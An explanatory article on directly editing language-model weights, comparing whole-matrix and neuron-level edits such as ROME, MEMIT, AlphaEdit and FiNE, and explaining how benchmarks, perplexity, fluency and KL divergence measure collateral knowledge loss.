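# Collateral capability loss from weight edits: whole-matrix projection, row-level edits, and how retained knowledge is measured

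## What is a weight edit, and what do "whole-matrix" and "row-level" mean?

A weight edit is a direct change to the weights of a trained language model. The weights are numbers stored in large matrices, and together they determine which word the model predicts next. Further training on new examples can correct one fact or suppress one behaviour, but it takes computing time and can itself cause the loss of other learned knowledge or abilities. Weight editing instead involves computing an update ΔW for one or a few matrices and adding it, so that each edited matrix W becomes W + ΔW.

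*Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) uses the example of a model that completes "Chrome was developed by" with "Google". After the edit, the model should answer "Apple" and its unrelated knowledge should stay the same. Preserving that knowledge is the hard part, because the matrix that helps produce "Google" also helps produce answers about tennis and French verbs. Editing requires access to the weights, so most of the research uses open-weight models, which anyone can download.

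### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, often a few thousand numbers long. This running vector is the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the stream: the output of an attention block and the output of a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this for layer l as

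h_l = h_{l−1} + a_l + m_l

where h is the stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of all the block outputs so far, which is how *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it. An edit in layer 5 therefore alters the input to every layer above it.

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, and a head can bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP works only on the current token, a division that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out in the same terms. Edits that correct facts mostly target the MLP, which has an input matrix, a simple non-linear function σ and an output matrix:

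m = W_out σ(W_in x)

W_in maps the stream to a longer vector, σ acts on each of its coordinates separately, and W_out maps the result back to the stream's length. Each coordinate of the longer vector is a neuron, and the number it holds is the neuron's activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined a model with a stream of 1,024 numbers and 4,096 neurons in each of its 16 layers. MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a transformer of that design.

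Newer models mostly use a gated MLP, which has two input matrices. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) labels them W_gate and W_up, and labels the output matrix W_down. A neuron's activation is then the product of two numbers, one from each input matrix, but the neuron still has a single set of outgoing weights. (W_out, W_proj and W_down are three papers' names for the same matrix.)

### Rows, columns and neurons

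We write y = Wx, with x and y as column vectors. Row i of W holds all the weights that produce output coordinate i, and column j holds the weights that multiply input coordinate j in every output. For example, if W is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), then y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Changing the second row alters only y₂, while changing the second column alters both outputs, but only when x₂ is not zero.

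In an MLP, a neuron's incoming weights are a row of the input matrix, W_in (or a row in each of two input matrices if the MLP is gated), and its outgoing weights are a column of the output matrix, W_out. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this layout. Neuron j adds its activation times column j of W_down (the output matrix) to the residual stream, and an attention head adds its result through a block of columns in the attention output matrix. Editing a neuron's row of W_in changes when it becomes active, while editing its column of W_out changes what it adds to the stream when it is active. Each row of W_out is shared by all the neurons, so editing one changes a single coordinate of what every neuron adds to the stream.

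Papers differ on whether a neuron's outgoing weights are a row or a column. Geva and colleagues treat vectors as rows and multiply from the other side, so a neuron's outgoing weights are a row of their matrix. Other papers switch between the two terms. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) score neuron i by column i of a matrix product, then describe adding a vector to the "i-th row" of W_out. That vector has the length of the residual stream, so in their own notation it fits only a column. In *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024) write of "altering specific rows of weights" where their equations pick out columns. Most such cases can be resolved by checking the length of the edited vector. If it matches the length of the residual stream, the edit concerns one neuron's output.

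"Row-level edit" is best understood as any edit that changes only a few rows or columns of a weight matrix, usually the weights of chosen neurons. A whole-matrix edit may change every entry.

### Keys and values

Both kinds of edit draw on the idea that an MLP stores knowledge as key-value pairs, but there are two versions of this idea, and each supports a different kind of edit.

Geva and colleagues treat each neuron as one memory. The incoming weights are its key, a pattern to match against the input, and the outgoing weights are its value. They sampled 160 neurons and asked graduate students to examine the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. If neurons were that separate, you could correct a fact by rewriting a column or two.

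The same experiments give reasons for doubt. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top predicted token differed from every individual neuron's top token. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that neurons in newer gated models are still fairly easy to interpret. But keeping only the ten most active neurons in a middle layer accounted for just 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the output depends on the many other neurons.

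Meng and colleagues work with the crowd. They treat the whole output matrix as a linear associative memory, in which the key k is the entire vector of neuron activations that W_out receives, taken at the last token of the subject's name, and the value v is the entire output vector. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention.) One matrix holds many such pairs at once, so that WK ≈ V, with the keys as columns of K and the values as columns of V. To insert a new fact, their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, finds a value v* that makes the model produce the new answer, and then solves for the update that sends k to v* while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible in the least-squares sense:

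ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here Λ is a vector proportional to the gap v* − Wk, and C = KKᵀ, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, summarises which keys are common. The factor C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions that many other keys share. It also spreads the update over nearly all the columns, so this is a whole-matrix edit.

### Rank, support and norm

ROME's update has rank one, but a rank-one update can still have a large support or norm. Rank is the number of independent directions in which an update can move the output. Support is the set of entries, rows or columns that it changes. Norm is its overall magnitude, commonly the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Three updates to a 3 × 3 matrix show that these properties can vary largely independently.

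| Update ΔW | Rank | Entries changed | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every entry | 1 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 2, 2 and 1 down one column, zeros elsewhere | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 along the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 0.17 |

Any rank-one update has the form uvᵀ, so its entry in row i and column j is u_i v_j, which is zero only if u_i or v_j is zero. Ordinarily u and v have no zero entries, and the update changes every weight in the matrix. Pan and colleagues count 4.5 × 10⁷ modified weights for one ROME edit of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. That is every entry of a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix, although u and v together contain only 15,104 numbers. Their own method, FiNE, edits about 20 neurons per fact and changes fewer than 10⁵ weights.

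An edit to one neuron's outgoing weights is also a rank-one update, with a single non-zero entry in v, so low rank doesn't distinguish the two families. They differ in which inputs they affect. An update uvᵀ changes the output by u(v·x), so a one-column edit has no effect when its neuron's activation is zero, however large the edit's norm. The update with 0.1 in every entry has no effect on inputs whose coordinates sum to zero. An update that changes every weight can therefore leave some inputs unaffected, while a one-column edit can affect half of all text if its neuron is active that often.

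Conversely, an update can have small support but high rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights changed by no more than 10⁻⁵, yet in the four models whose rank they report, the update matrices averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. The changed weights were scattered across nearly all the matrices, so these updates are sparse but not row-level.

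### Two uses of "projection"

Papers on editing use "projection" for two operations with different purposes (and, confusingly, for the output matrix itself, the "down-projection").

Projecting a weight matrix W means multiplying it on the left by a matrix that deletes one direction from W's output. This removes something the model already does, such as a tendency to refuse requests. Researchers can project a whole matrix or only part of one. To stop irrelevant details in maths problems from misleading models, Fu and colleagues project only the outgoing weights of selected neurons and heads.

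Projecting the update means leaving W alone and multiplying ΔW on the right by a matrix P, as in *AlphaEdit* (2024). P is chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are keys that stand for knowledge to keep. The edited matrix then returns the same values for those keys as before. This step restricts the new change and removes nothing from the model. If the new fact's key overlaps heavily with the protected ones, the projection weakens the edit, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that edits still disturb the protected knowledge somewhat because the projection is only approximate.

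In two dimensions, deleting the output direction (1, 0) from W sets the first row of W to zero, which permanently removes the first output coordinate. Protecting the key (1, 0) instead sets the first column of the update ΔW to zero and removes nothing from W itself. In this special case, the projected update is also a column-level edit. Real keys don't line up with single neurons, so in practice a projected update changes entries throughout the matrix.

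### Collateral loss

Collateral loss is any fall in knowledge or ability outside the purpose of the edit. The definition includes the purpose because some side effects are correct. Pan and colleagues take a model that names Tokyo as the next Olympic host city and edit the answer to Los Angeles. The model should now answer "No" when asked whether the next Games are in Tokyo, and that change is part of the edit. It should still answer "Every 4 years" when asked how often the Games take place, and any other answer is collateral loss.

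In an example of this loss from the same paper, LLaMA-2 gave the actress Jean Smart's birthplace as Hradec Kralove in the Czech Republic after ROME had changed her occupation to cello teacher. After the same edit with FiNE, the model still answered Seattle. FiNE's developers chose this single example. The loss can also extend well beyond the edit's subject. Jiang and colleagues describe models that produce repetitive or nonsensical text after many edits.

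Collateral loss can't be judged without knowing whether the edit worked, since an edit that does nothing preserves everything. In Park and colleagues' results on CounterFact, a set of false facts for insertion into models, the unedited model scores 0 for efficacy (how often the intended change appears) and 100 for specificity (how often unrelated answers survive). On a second set of questions, zsRE, they tested MEND, which uses an auxiliary network to generate its updates, and MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. With Llama-3-8B, MEND had a specificity of 89.7 compared with MEMIT's 47.5, but its efficacy was 0.0 compared with MEMIT's 89.3.

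This matters most for row-level edits. Pan and colleagues tested Knowledge Neurons, an early neuron-level method, on Llama-3-8B. The edited model produced the new answer in 17.1% of cases, less often than the unedited model did at 23.1%, while ROME's edits succeeded 99.4% of the time. Pan and colleagues therefore mark Knowledge Neurons' scores on their two tests of locality (another name for specificity) as invalid, even though those scores, 82.6% and 87.6%, were well above ROME's 41.9% and 31.5%.

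Partial success distorts a comparison in the same way. Halving ΔW halves the disturbance it adds to every output of the matrix, but also weakens the intended change. A locality advantage is therefore meaningful only when the edits being compared succeed about equally often.

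## How is retained knowledge measured?

To find out what an edit changed, researchers run the same prompts through the model before and after the edit and compare the results. The prompts range from rewordings of the edited fact, to facts about the same or similar subjects, to exam questions on other topics, to ordinary text unrelated to the edit. Most papers use several of these sets because some losses show up on one set but not another. Some common scores also stay fairly high even when the model has stopped working.

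### Tests around the edit

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records. Record 1067 moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

| Part of the record | Content | Property tested |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" (true answer Ankara, new answer Glasgow) | Efficacy |
| Two paraphrases | "Gazi University is headquartered in" and "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" | Generality |
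| Ten neighbourhood prompts | The same question about TRT Avaz, TRT Haber, AnadoluJet, Agricultural Bank (twice), the Turkish Historical Society, the Turkish Red Crescent, the National Intelligence Organization, and the football clubs Gençlerbirliği and MKE Ankaragücü | Locality |
| Generation prompts | Three openings for longer text, each used several times: how to get to the headquarters, what surrounds it, and which restaurants are nearby | Quality of free text |

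The neighbouring subjects all have their headquarters in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose them because the model represents similar subjects in similar ways, so an edit is most likely to affect them too.

CounterFact measures efficacy, the edit's success rate, by checking whether the model now gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara. It measures generality, how often the change carries over to other wordings, by making the same comparison on the two paraphrases. If efficacy is high but generality is low, the new answer depends on the wording of one sentence. Constrained fine-tuning, which retrains one layer while limiting how far each weight can move, had an efficacy of 99.1% on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) but a generality of 48.7%.

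CounterFact measures locality, the survival of answers outside the edit, as the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the true answer (Ankara) remains more probable than the new one (Glasgow). A drop in this score means that the new answer has spread to similar subjects. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 78.1% because it already prefers the false answer for some neighbours. A study that first discards such cases starts from 100%. ROME lowers the score from 78.1% to 75.4%.

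Because these scores compare only two words, a model with no knowledge left would still get about half the comparisons right. *AlphaEdit* reports that after 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEND, GPT-2 XL scored 50.8% for efficacy and 49.2% for locality, both close to chance. After 2,000 zsRE edits with MEND, it answered none of the test questions correctly. A locality of 50% on CounterFact is therefore closer to losing all the knowledge tested than to losing half of it. The comparison also ignores every other word, so if the model now places TRT Haber in London, the fact still counts as retained as long as the model rates Ankara as more likely than Glasgow.

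zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is an older set of questions with exact answers, so guessing between two words doesn't help. Its edits insert true facts. One record has the year in which the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike. The unrelated question tests locality, but not well. Unedited GPT-2 XL got 24.2% of these questions right, and after single edits with seven different methods the figure was always between 23.2% and 24.9%. Two of the seven, MEND and the similar Knowledge Editor, cut locality on CounterFact from 78.1% to 37.9% and 30.9%.

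Meng and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because the unrelated question comes from a huge pool of facts and rarely lies near the edit. The model also gets three-quarters of the questions wrong before the edit, so accuracy can't fall on those.

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) introduces KnowEdit, a benchmark that combines six datasets. One is a revised zsRE, and two contain facts from Wikidata, either recent or deliberately false. The edits in WikiBio correct false sentences in generated biographies, those in ConvSent change the sentiment that a chatbot expresses about a topic, and those in Sanitation replace private details with "I don't know". For most of these datasets, locality is the share of answers that the edit leaves unchanged, whether or not they were right. Locality therefore falls if an edit changes a model's answer from one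 wrong capital to another, even though accuracy stays the same. It also falls if the edit happens to correct the answer, even though accuracy rises.

KnowEdit also uses different nearby facts from CounterFact, which keeps the relation (here, the location of headquarters) and varies the subject. KnowEdit mostly asks about another relation of the same subject, as in the question about how often the Olympic Games take place. Pan and colleagues found that at most 0.9% of the locality prompts in three KnowEdit datasets change the subject.

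The choice of test questions can decide whether an edit looks safe. On the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, ROME's locality on CounterFact was 78.9%, not far below the unedited model's 83.0%. On KnowEdit's false Wikidata facts, only 37.4% of answers about the subject's other attributes stayed the same. On questions with several correct answers, such as the names of someone's children, the edited model kept the other answers in 33.1% of cases. The scoring rules differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But one would expect a gap, because ROME computes its key from the subject's name without the relation. For example, other questions about Gazi University produce much the same key as the question about its headquarters.

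### Tests of a fact's consequences

If an edit changes Gazi University's location to Glasgow, the model should also place it in Scotland. KnowEdit tests this under the name portability, using other names for the subject, questions that need another reasoning step, and logically related facts, such as the same fact in reverse. Other benchmarks focus on such consequences. *Stable Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2024) describes RippleEdits, which has 5,000 edits, and MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts. *UniEdit* (2025) builds similar chains from knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) covering 25 domains.

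Weight edits do badly on these tests. In Pan and colleagues' results for GPT-J, 99.2% of ROME's edits succeeded, but the model's accuracy rose from 18.6% to only 29.2% on reasoning questions and from 14.8% to 16.1% on logically related facts. This is partly because ROME's edits work in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and its reverse takes two edits.

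A low portability score means the model now holds contradictory facts. It doesn't show that the edit destroyed anything, since the model may have kept the consequences of the old fact. Portability is therefore better treated as part of an edit's success than as a measure of collateral loss. *Stable Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* also criticises existing datasets for not checking other facts about the old and new answers. For example, an edit that places a university in Glasgow could disturb what the model knows about Glasgow.

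### How the evaluator obtains an answer

Scores near the edit also depend on whether the model writes the whole answer itself. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct answer up to each token and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Los Angeles", a model that would never have started with "Los" can still get credit for "Angeles". In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) let the models write their answers unaided and found that weight edits performed poorly.

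Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, did the same and used another language model to judge the answers. They made 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit's method succeeded in 70.1% of cases when the prompt presented the task as question answering, and in 48.1% without that framing. MEMIT succeeded in 0.1% of cases either way. *AlphaEdit* reports 94.5% efficacy for its method on zsRE after 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The smaller number of edits may explain some of the difference, but Ikram and colleagues argue that teacher forcing inflates such results by revealing the answer's content and length.

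### Broad benchmarks

Prompts related to the edit can't show whether the model can still do arithmetic or knows any law, so most papers add general exams. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. It mainly tests stored knowledge, although the mathematics and physics questions also require calculation. CommonsenseQA also mainly tests stored knowledge, using five-option questions about everyday life, such as where people usually keep an object.

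ARC consists of school science questions. Papers generally use its Challenge set, which contains the questions that simple word-matching programs got wrong, so a model needs both facts and some reasoning. TruthfulQA covers topics on which many people hold false beliefs, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A good score requires both knowledge and a tendency not to repeat popular errors.

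The other common benchmarks require few facts. GSM8K consists of primary-school arithmetic word problems that each take several steps. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) has 23 tasks on which earlier language models did worse than the average human rater. Most of these tasks test reasoning, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using no commas, so a model can get a perfect score while writing nonsense about the topic.

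These tests can disagree sharply about the same model. The table gives some of Ikram and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 zsRE edits.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 69.5 | 58.0 | 50.7 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 68.8 | 40.5 | 52.8 | 6.5 | 19.4 |
| MEMIT | 22.9 | 23.5 | 51.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

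Sequential fine-tuning lowered the model's MMLU score by less than one point, but the model could then solve hardly any word problems. Reporting only MMLU would have missed this loss. The failure doesn't prove that the model had forgotten arithmetic, because the solution to a word problem runs to many tokens and one mistake can spoil the result, while an MMLU answer is a single letter.

After the MEMIT edits, the model's MMLU score was close to the 25% that guessing would give. Yet its TruthfulQA score was slightly higher than before the edits, so a stable TruthfulQA score is very weak evidence that a model still works.

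Lost knowledge alone does not explain a score far below chance, because a model without the relevant knowledge could still guess a letter. In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) switched off ten neurons in LLaMA2-7B that were active across several subjects. Accuracy on MMLU's college biology questions fell from 37.5% to 4.2%, and the model produced brackets and corrupted symbols, so much of the drop reflects a failure to answer in the expected format.

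*AlphaEdit* combines MMLU with five short classification tasks. The model judges the sentiment of film reviews, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and (in two of the tasks) whether one sentence follows from another. These five tasks detect damage to basic language understanding, but a model could lose many facts and still do well on them.

### What recent papers report

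CounterFact and zsRE are still the standard sources of edits in 2025 and 2026. Liu and colleagues use both, as do Ikram and colleagues. *AnyEdit* (2025) also uses them, but adds EditEverything, a collection of longer and more varied texts, because the older sets reduce all knowledge to a subject, a relation and an object. For general ability, Liu and colleagues report MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, BBH and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Of these, Ikram and colleagues report only MMLU and GSM8K. A claim that one method preserves "general ability" better than another can therefore rest on largely different tests.

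Some of the older scores are at or near their maximum. ROME reached 100.0% efficacy for single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL in 2022, and AlphaEdit reached 98.9% on Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits. Locality still has room to improve, since it fell from 89.5% to 67.9% in the same AlphaEdit experiment. Efficacy also has room to improve when it is measured on answers that models write themselves. The best method in Ikram and colleagues' comparison reached only 80.5% on zsRE.

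The strongest current models score above 90% on both MMLU and GSM8K, so these benchmarks no longer separate them well. This matters less for measuring loss from weight edits, because researchers mostly edit much smaller models and a high starting score leaves plenty of room for a fall. However, the benchmarks can miss damage on questions that a model answers very confidently, because an edit can weaken the knowledge behind an answer considerably before the answer changes.

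### Measures that need no answer key

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, such as a Wikipedia article. At each position, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. An edit that cuts the last probability from 1/8 to 1/64 raises the perplexity to 8.

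A large rise in perplexity means that the model has become worse at predicting language in general. But most tokens in a text are common words, word endings and punctuation, which the model can predict without knowing many facts. Suppose an edit makes one correct name in a 1,000-token article 100 times less probable. Perplexity is then multiplied by 100^(1/1000), a rise of less than 0.5% (from 10 to about 10.05, for example), even though the model has probably lost the fact.

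Perplexity is also a poor test of a method designed to keep it stable. CrispEdit restricts its updates to directions that barely change the model's loss on Wikipedia samples, and that loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Stable perplexity on Wikipedia would show that the restriction worked, but it would be little evidence that the model kept abilities that Wikipedia text doesn't exercise.

Fluency is measured on text that the edited model writes. Evaluators count the two-word and three-word sequences, calculate the entropy −Σ f log₂ f of the frequencies f for each length, and take a weighted average of the two. Repetitive text has low entropy. On the scale that most papers use, intact models score around 600, and unconstrained fine-tuning on single facts reduced GPT-J's score from 621.8 to 387.8.

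Fluency scores can miss less obvious damage. ROME and constrained fine-tuning had almost identical scores on GPT-2 XL, 621.9 and 621.4, but fifteen volunteers who compared the texts found ROME's somewhat less fluent. An edit can also introduce new errors into fluent text. After a constrained fine-tuning edit to place Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL produced text describing the island as a university campus. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift" and say it is easier to spot by reading than to measure.

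KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the two models directly. At a given position, let p(t) be the original model's probability for token t and q(t) the edited model's. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the edited model gives very little probability to tokens that the original considered likely. Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens and the prompt concerns the headquarters of TRT Haber, before and after the Gazi University edit. The probabilities are invented.

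| Token | Original p | Edited q | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankara | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| Istanbul | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.056 |
| Glasgow | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.090 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.202 |

Ankara is still the top answer and still ahead of Glasgow, so both KnowEdit and CounterFact would count this fact as retained. We can tell from the divergence of 0.20 that the distribution has shifted, and from the individual probabilities that Glasgow has become six times as likely. A few more edits of this kind could change the answer. Swapping p and q gives 0.32 instead of 0.20, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the paper states the direction.

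*Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) describes CounterFact+, an extension of CounterFact that also tests for changes in the next-token distribution. KnowEdit uses KL divergence as its locality score for ConvSent, where a chatbot's reply has no single correct wording.

KL divergence counts every change, good or bad, so it can rise without any loss of knowledge. This happens if the edited model prefers "big" where the original preferred "large", or if the edit corrects a mistake. The choice of text also matters, because ROME and FiNE both penalise KL divergence on prompts about the edited subject while they calculate the edit. A low value on those prompts is partly a result of the method's own objective, so an independent test has to use other text.

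### What an average hides

These measures are usually averages, and an average can barely change even when the model loses much of its knowledge in one area. If one of MMLU's 57 subjects falls by 20 points and the others stay the same, the mean over subjects falls by only 20/57, or 0.35 points. If each of the other 56 subjects gained 0.36 points, the mean wouldn't fall at all.

Some evaluators average over MMLU's 14,042 test questions instead, which gives larger subjects more weight. A 20-point fall in a subject with 100 questions lowers the overall score by 0.14 points, while the same fall in professional law, which has 1,534 questions, lowers it by 2.2 points.

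Averaging over benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them. Ikram and colleagues report that CrispEdit keeps the loss of general ability below 1% on average. After the zsRE edits, the model's mean score on five benchmarks was 63.8, compared with 64.2 before editing. But its ARC-Challenge score fell from 58.0 to 55.0, a drop nearly offset by a rise in GSM8K from 73.5 to 76.0. ARC-Challenge also fell by 4 points after the CounterFact edits and by 3 after edits from a third dataset. Sampling error may account for some of these drops, but a reader who sees only the average wouldn't know to check for them.

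Even the score for a single subject can hide losses. If an edit turns 60 correct answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 55 wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Meng and colleagues use the term "drawdown" for the number of unrelated facts that the model got right before the edit and gets wrong after it, which is 60 in this example.

The table below lists what each measure detects and an example of what it can miss.

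| Measure | Kind of loss it detects | Example of a loss it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | None directly (it shows whether the edit worked) | Any loss outside the edit |
| Generality | None directly (it shows whether the edit works in other wordings) | Any loss outside the edit |
| Locality on similar subjects (CounterFact) | Spread of the new answer to neighbouring subjects | Errors about the edited subject itself |
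| Locality on the same subject (KnowEdit) | Changed answers about the subject's other attributes | Spread to neighbouring subjects |
| Portability | Contradictions between the new fact and its consequences | Loss of unrelated facts |
| MMLU, CommonsenseQA | Broad loss of academic or everyday knowledge | Loss in one subject, or of the ability to write long answers |
| ARC-Challenge | Loss of school science knowledge and simple reasoning | Loss of specialist knowledge |
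| TruthfulQA | A greater tendency to repeat popular errors | Near-total loss of other abilities |
| GSM8K, BBH | Loss of multi-step reasoning | Loss of facts that the problems don't need |
| IFEval | Loss of instruction-following | False content in the right format |
| Perplexity | General damage to language prediction | Loss of single facts |
| Fluency | Repetitive text | Fluent falsehoods |
| KL divergence | Any shift in predictions on the chosen text, including shifts too small to change an answer | Changes on other text |

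## What does removing a direction from a whole matrix do to the model?

Removing a direction from a matrix takes away the part of its contribution to the residual stream that lies along that direction. The method relies on the observation that some behaviours depend on how far the stream points in a particular direction. For example, removing the directions behind a model's habit of guessing "he" or "she" from a person's job should weaken that habit. Researchers commonly estimate a direction by averaging the model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

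### The formula

Let d be the direction, written as a vector of length 1, and let y = Wx be the matrix's output for an input x. The dot product dᵀy measures how far y points along d. Multiplying d by that number gives the part of y that lies along d, and subtracting this part leaves

y′ = y − d(dᵀy) = (I − ddᵀ)Wx

where I is the identity matrix. The factor I − ddᵀ is the same for every input, so we can build it into the weights:

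W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

Multiplying W′ on the left by dᵀ gives dᵀW′ = dᵀW − (dᵀd)dᵀW = 0, because d has length 1 and so dᵀd = 1. The edited matrix's output therefore has no component along d for any input. For a given input, the part of the output perpendicular to d is unchanged. This also holds when Fu and colleagues apply the formula only to chosen neurons and heads.

Removing d from W changes the matrix by ΔW = −d(dᵀW). Since dᵀW is a row with one entry per column of W, ΔW is a column times a row and has rank one (or is zero, if W has no component along d). Each column w_j loses (dᵀw_j)d, so the edit changes every column that isn't exactly orthogonal to d, which in a trained matrix is practically every column. In an MLP's output matrix, this changes the outgoing weights of almost every neuron.

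Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, use a more general form:

W′ = W − αUUᵀWM

The columns of U are one or more perpendicular directions, α sets the strength of the edit, and M is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects columns of W. If U has one column, α = 1, and M selects every column of W, this is the formula above. If M selects only a few columns, the edit changes only those columns.

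### A worked example

Take d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and a matrix with four columns, each holding the outgoing weights of one neuron.

| Column before | Amount removed along d | Column after | Share of squared length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | (0, 0, 0) | 100% |
| (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0% |
| (1, 2, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24, 2) | 54% |
| (0, 0.5, 3) | 0.4 | (−0.24, 0.18, 3) | 2% |

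The amount removed from the third column, for example, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2.2. The squared size of the whole change is 5² + 0² + 2.2² + 0.4² = 30, and the first column accounts for 25 of that. The first neuron wrote only along d, so the edit sets all its output weights to zero. The second neuron wrote nothing along d, so its weights don't change.

If all four neurons have an activation of 1, the output changes from (4.8, 5.9, 7) to (0.24, −0.18, 7), which has no component along d. But activations vary, and the size of the weight change doesn't reflect them. If the fourth neuron has an activation of 10 and the others have 0, the edit removes 4 from the output along d. The fourth column barely changed, yet this is nearly as much as the edit removes when only the first neuron is active, with an activation of 1.

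The edit removes 62% of the original matrix's squared size of 48.25, which looks drastic because the example has only three output dimensions. In any complete set of perpendicular directions, the shares of the squared size that each direction accounts for add up to 100%, so in a model whose stream has 4,096 dimensions the average share is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%. A direction linked to a behaviour may account for much more than the average, but removing one direction is usually a small change by this measure.

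### What else lies along the direction

Collateral loss arises because the edit removes everything the matrix writes along d, whatever its purpose. Bolla and colleagues, who add known faults to small language models and compare ways of repairing them, give a one-column example. The column was originally (1, 2), and the damage added (3, 0), making it (4, 2). Subtracting the damage restores (1, 2). Projecting out the horizontal direction leaves (0, 2), because it also removes the original horizontal component of 1.

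Subtraction requires a record of what was added. No such record exists for a behaviour the model learned in training along with everything else, so an editor who removes it by removing a direction also loses the extra 1.

Removing d also weakens other features whose directions partly overlap with it. If the model represents another feature along a unit vector f, at an angle θ to d, the edit reduces the signal along f to sin²θ of its former strength. The signal is unaffected at 90°, loses a quarter of its strength at 60°, and loses three-quarters at 30°.

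Gender is a well-measured case in which a model needs some of the information that lies close to the stereotype. The model shouldn't favour "he" over "she" after "The salesperson laughed because", but it should after "The king laughed because". Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, tried to remove the stereotype from LLaMA models with a method called DAMA. In the seven-billion-parameter model, they multiplied the MLP output matrix in each of nine layers by a projection that deletes 256 directions.

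To measure the effect, they took words for people, each with a score for its stereotypical gender and another for its factual gender (whether the word is male or female by definition). They then fitted the model's preference for "he" over "she" as a weighted sum of the two scores. The weight on stereotype fell from 0.235 to −0.005, as intended, but the weight on factual gender also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038. Before the edit, a word that is male by definition raised the probability of "he" relative to "she" by about 32 percentage points more than a neutral word did. After the edit, the difference was only about 4 points.

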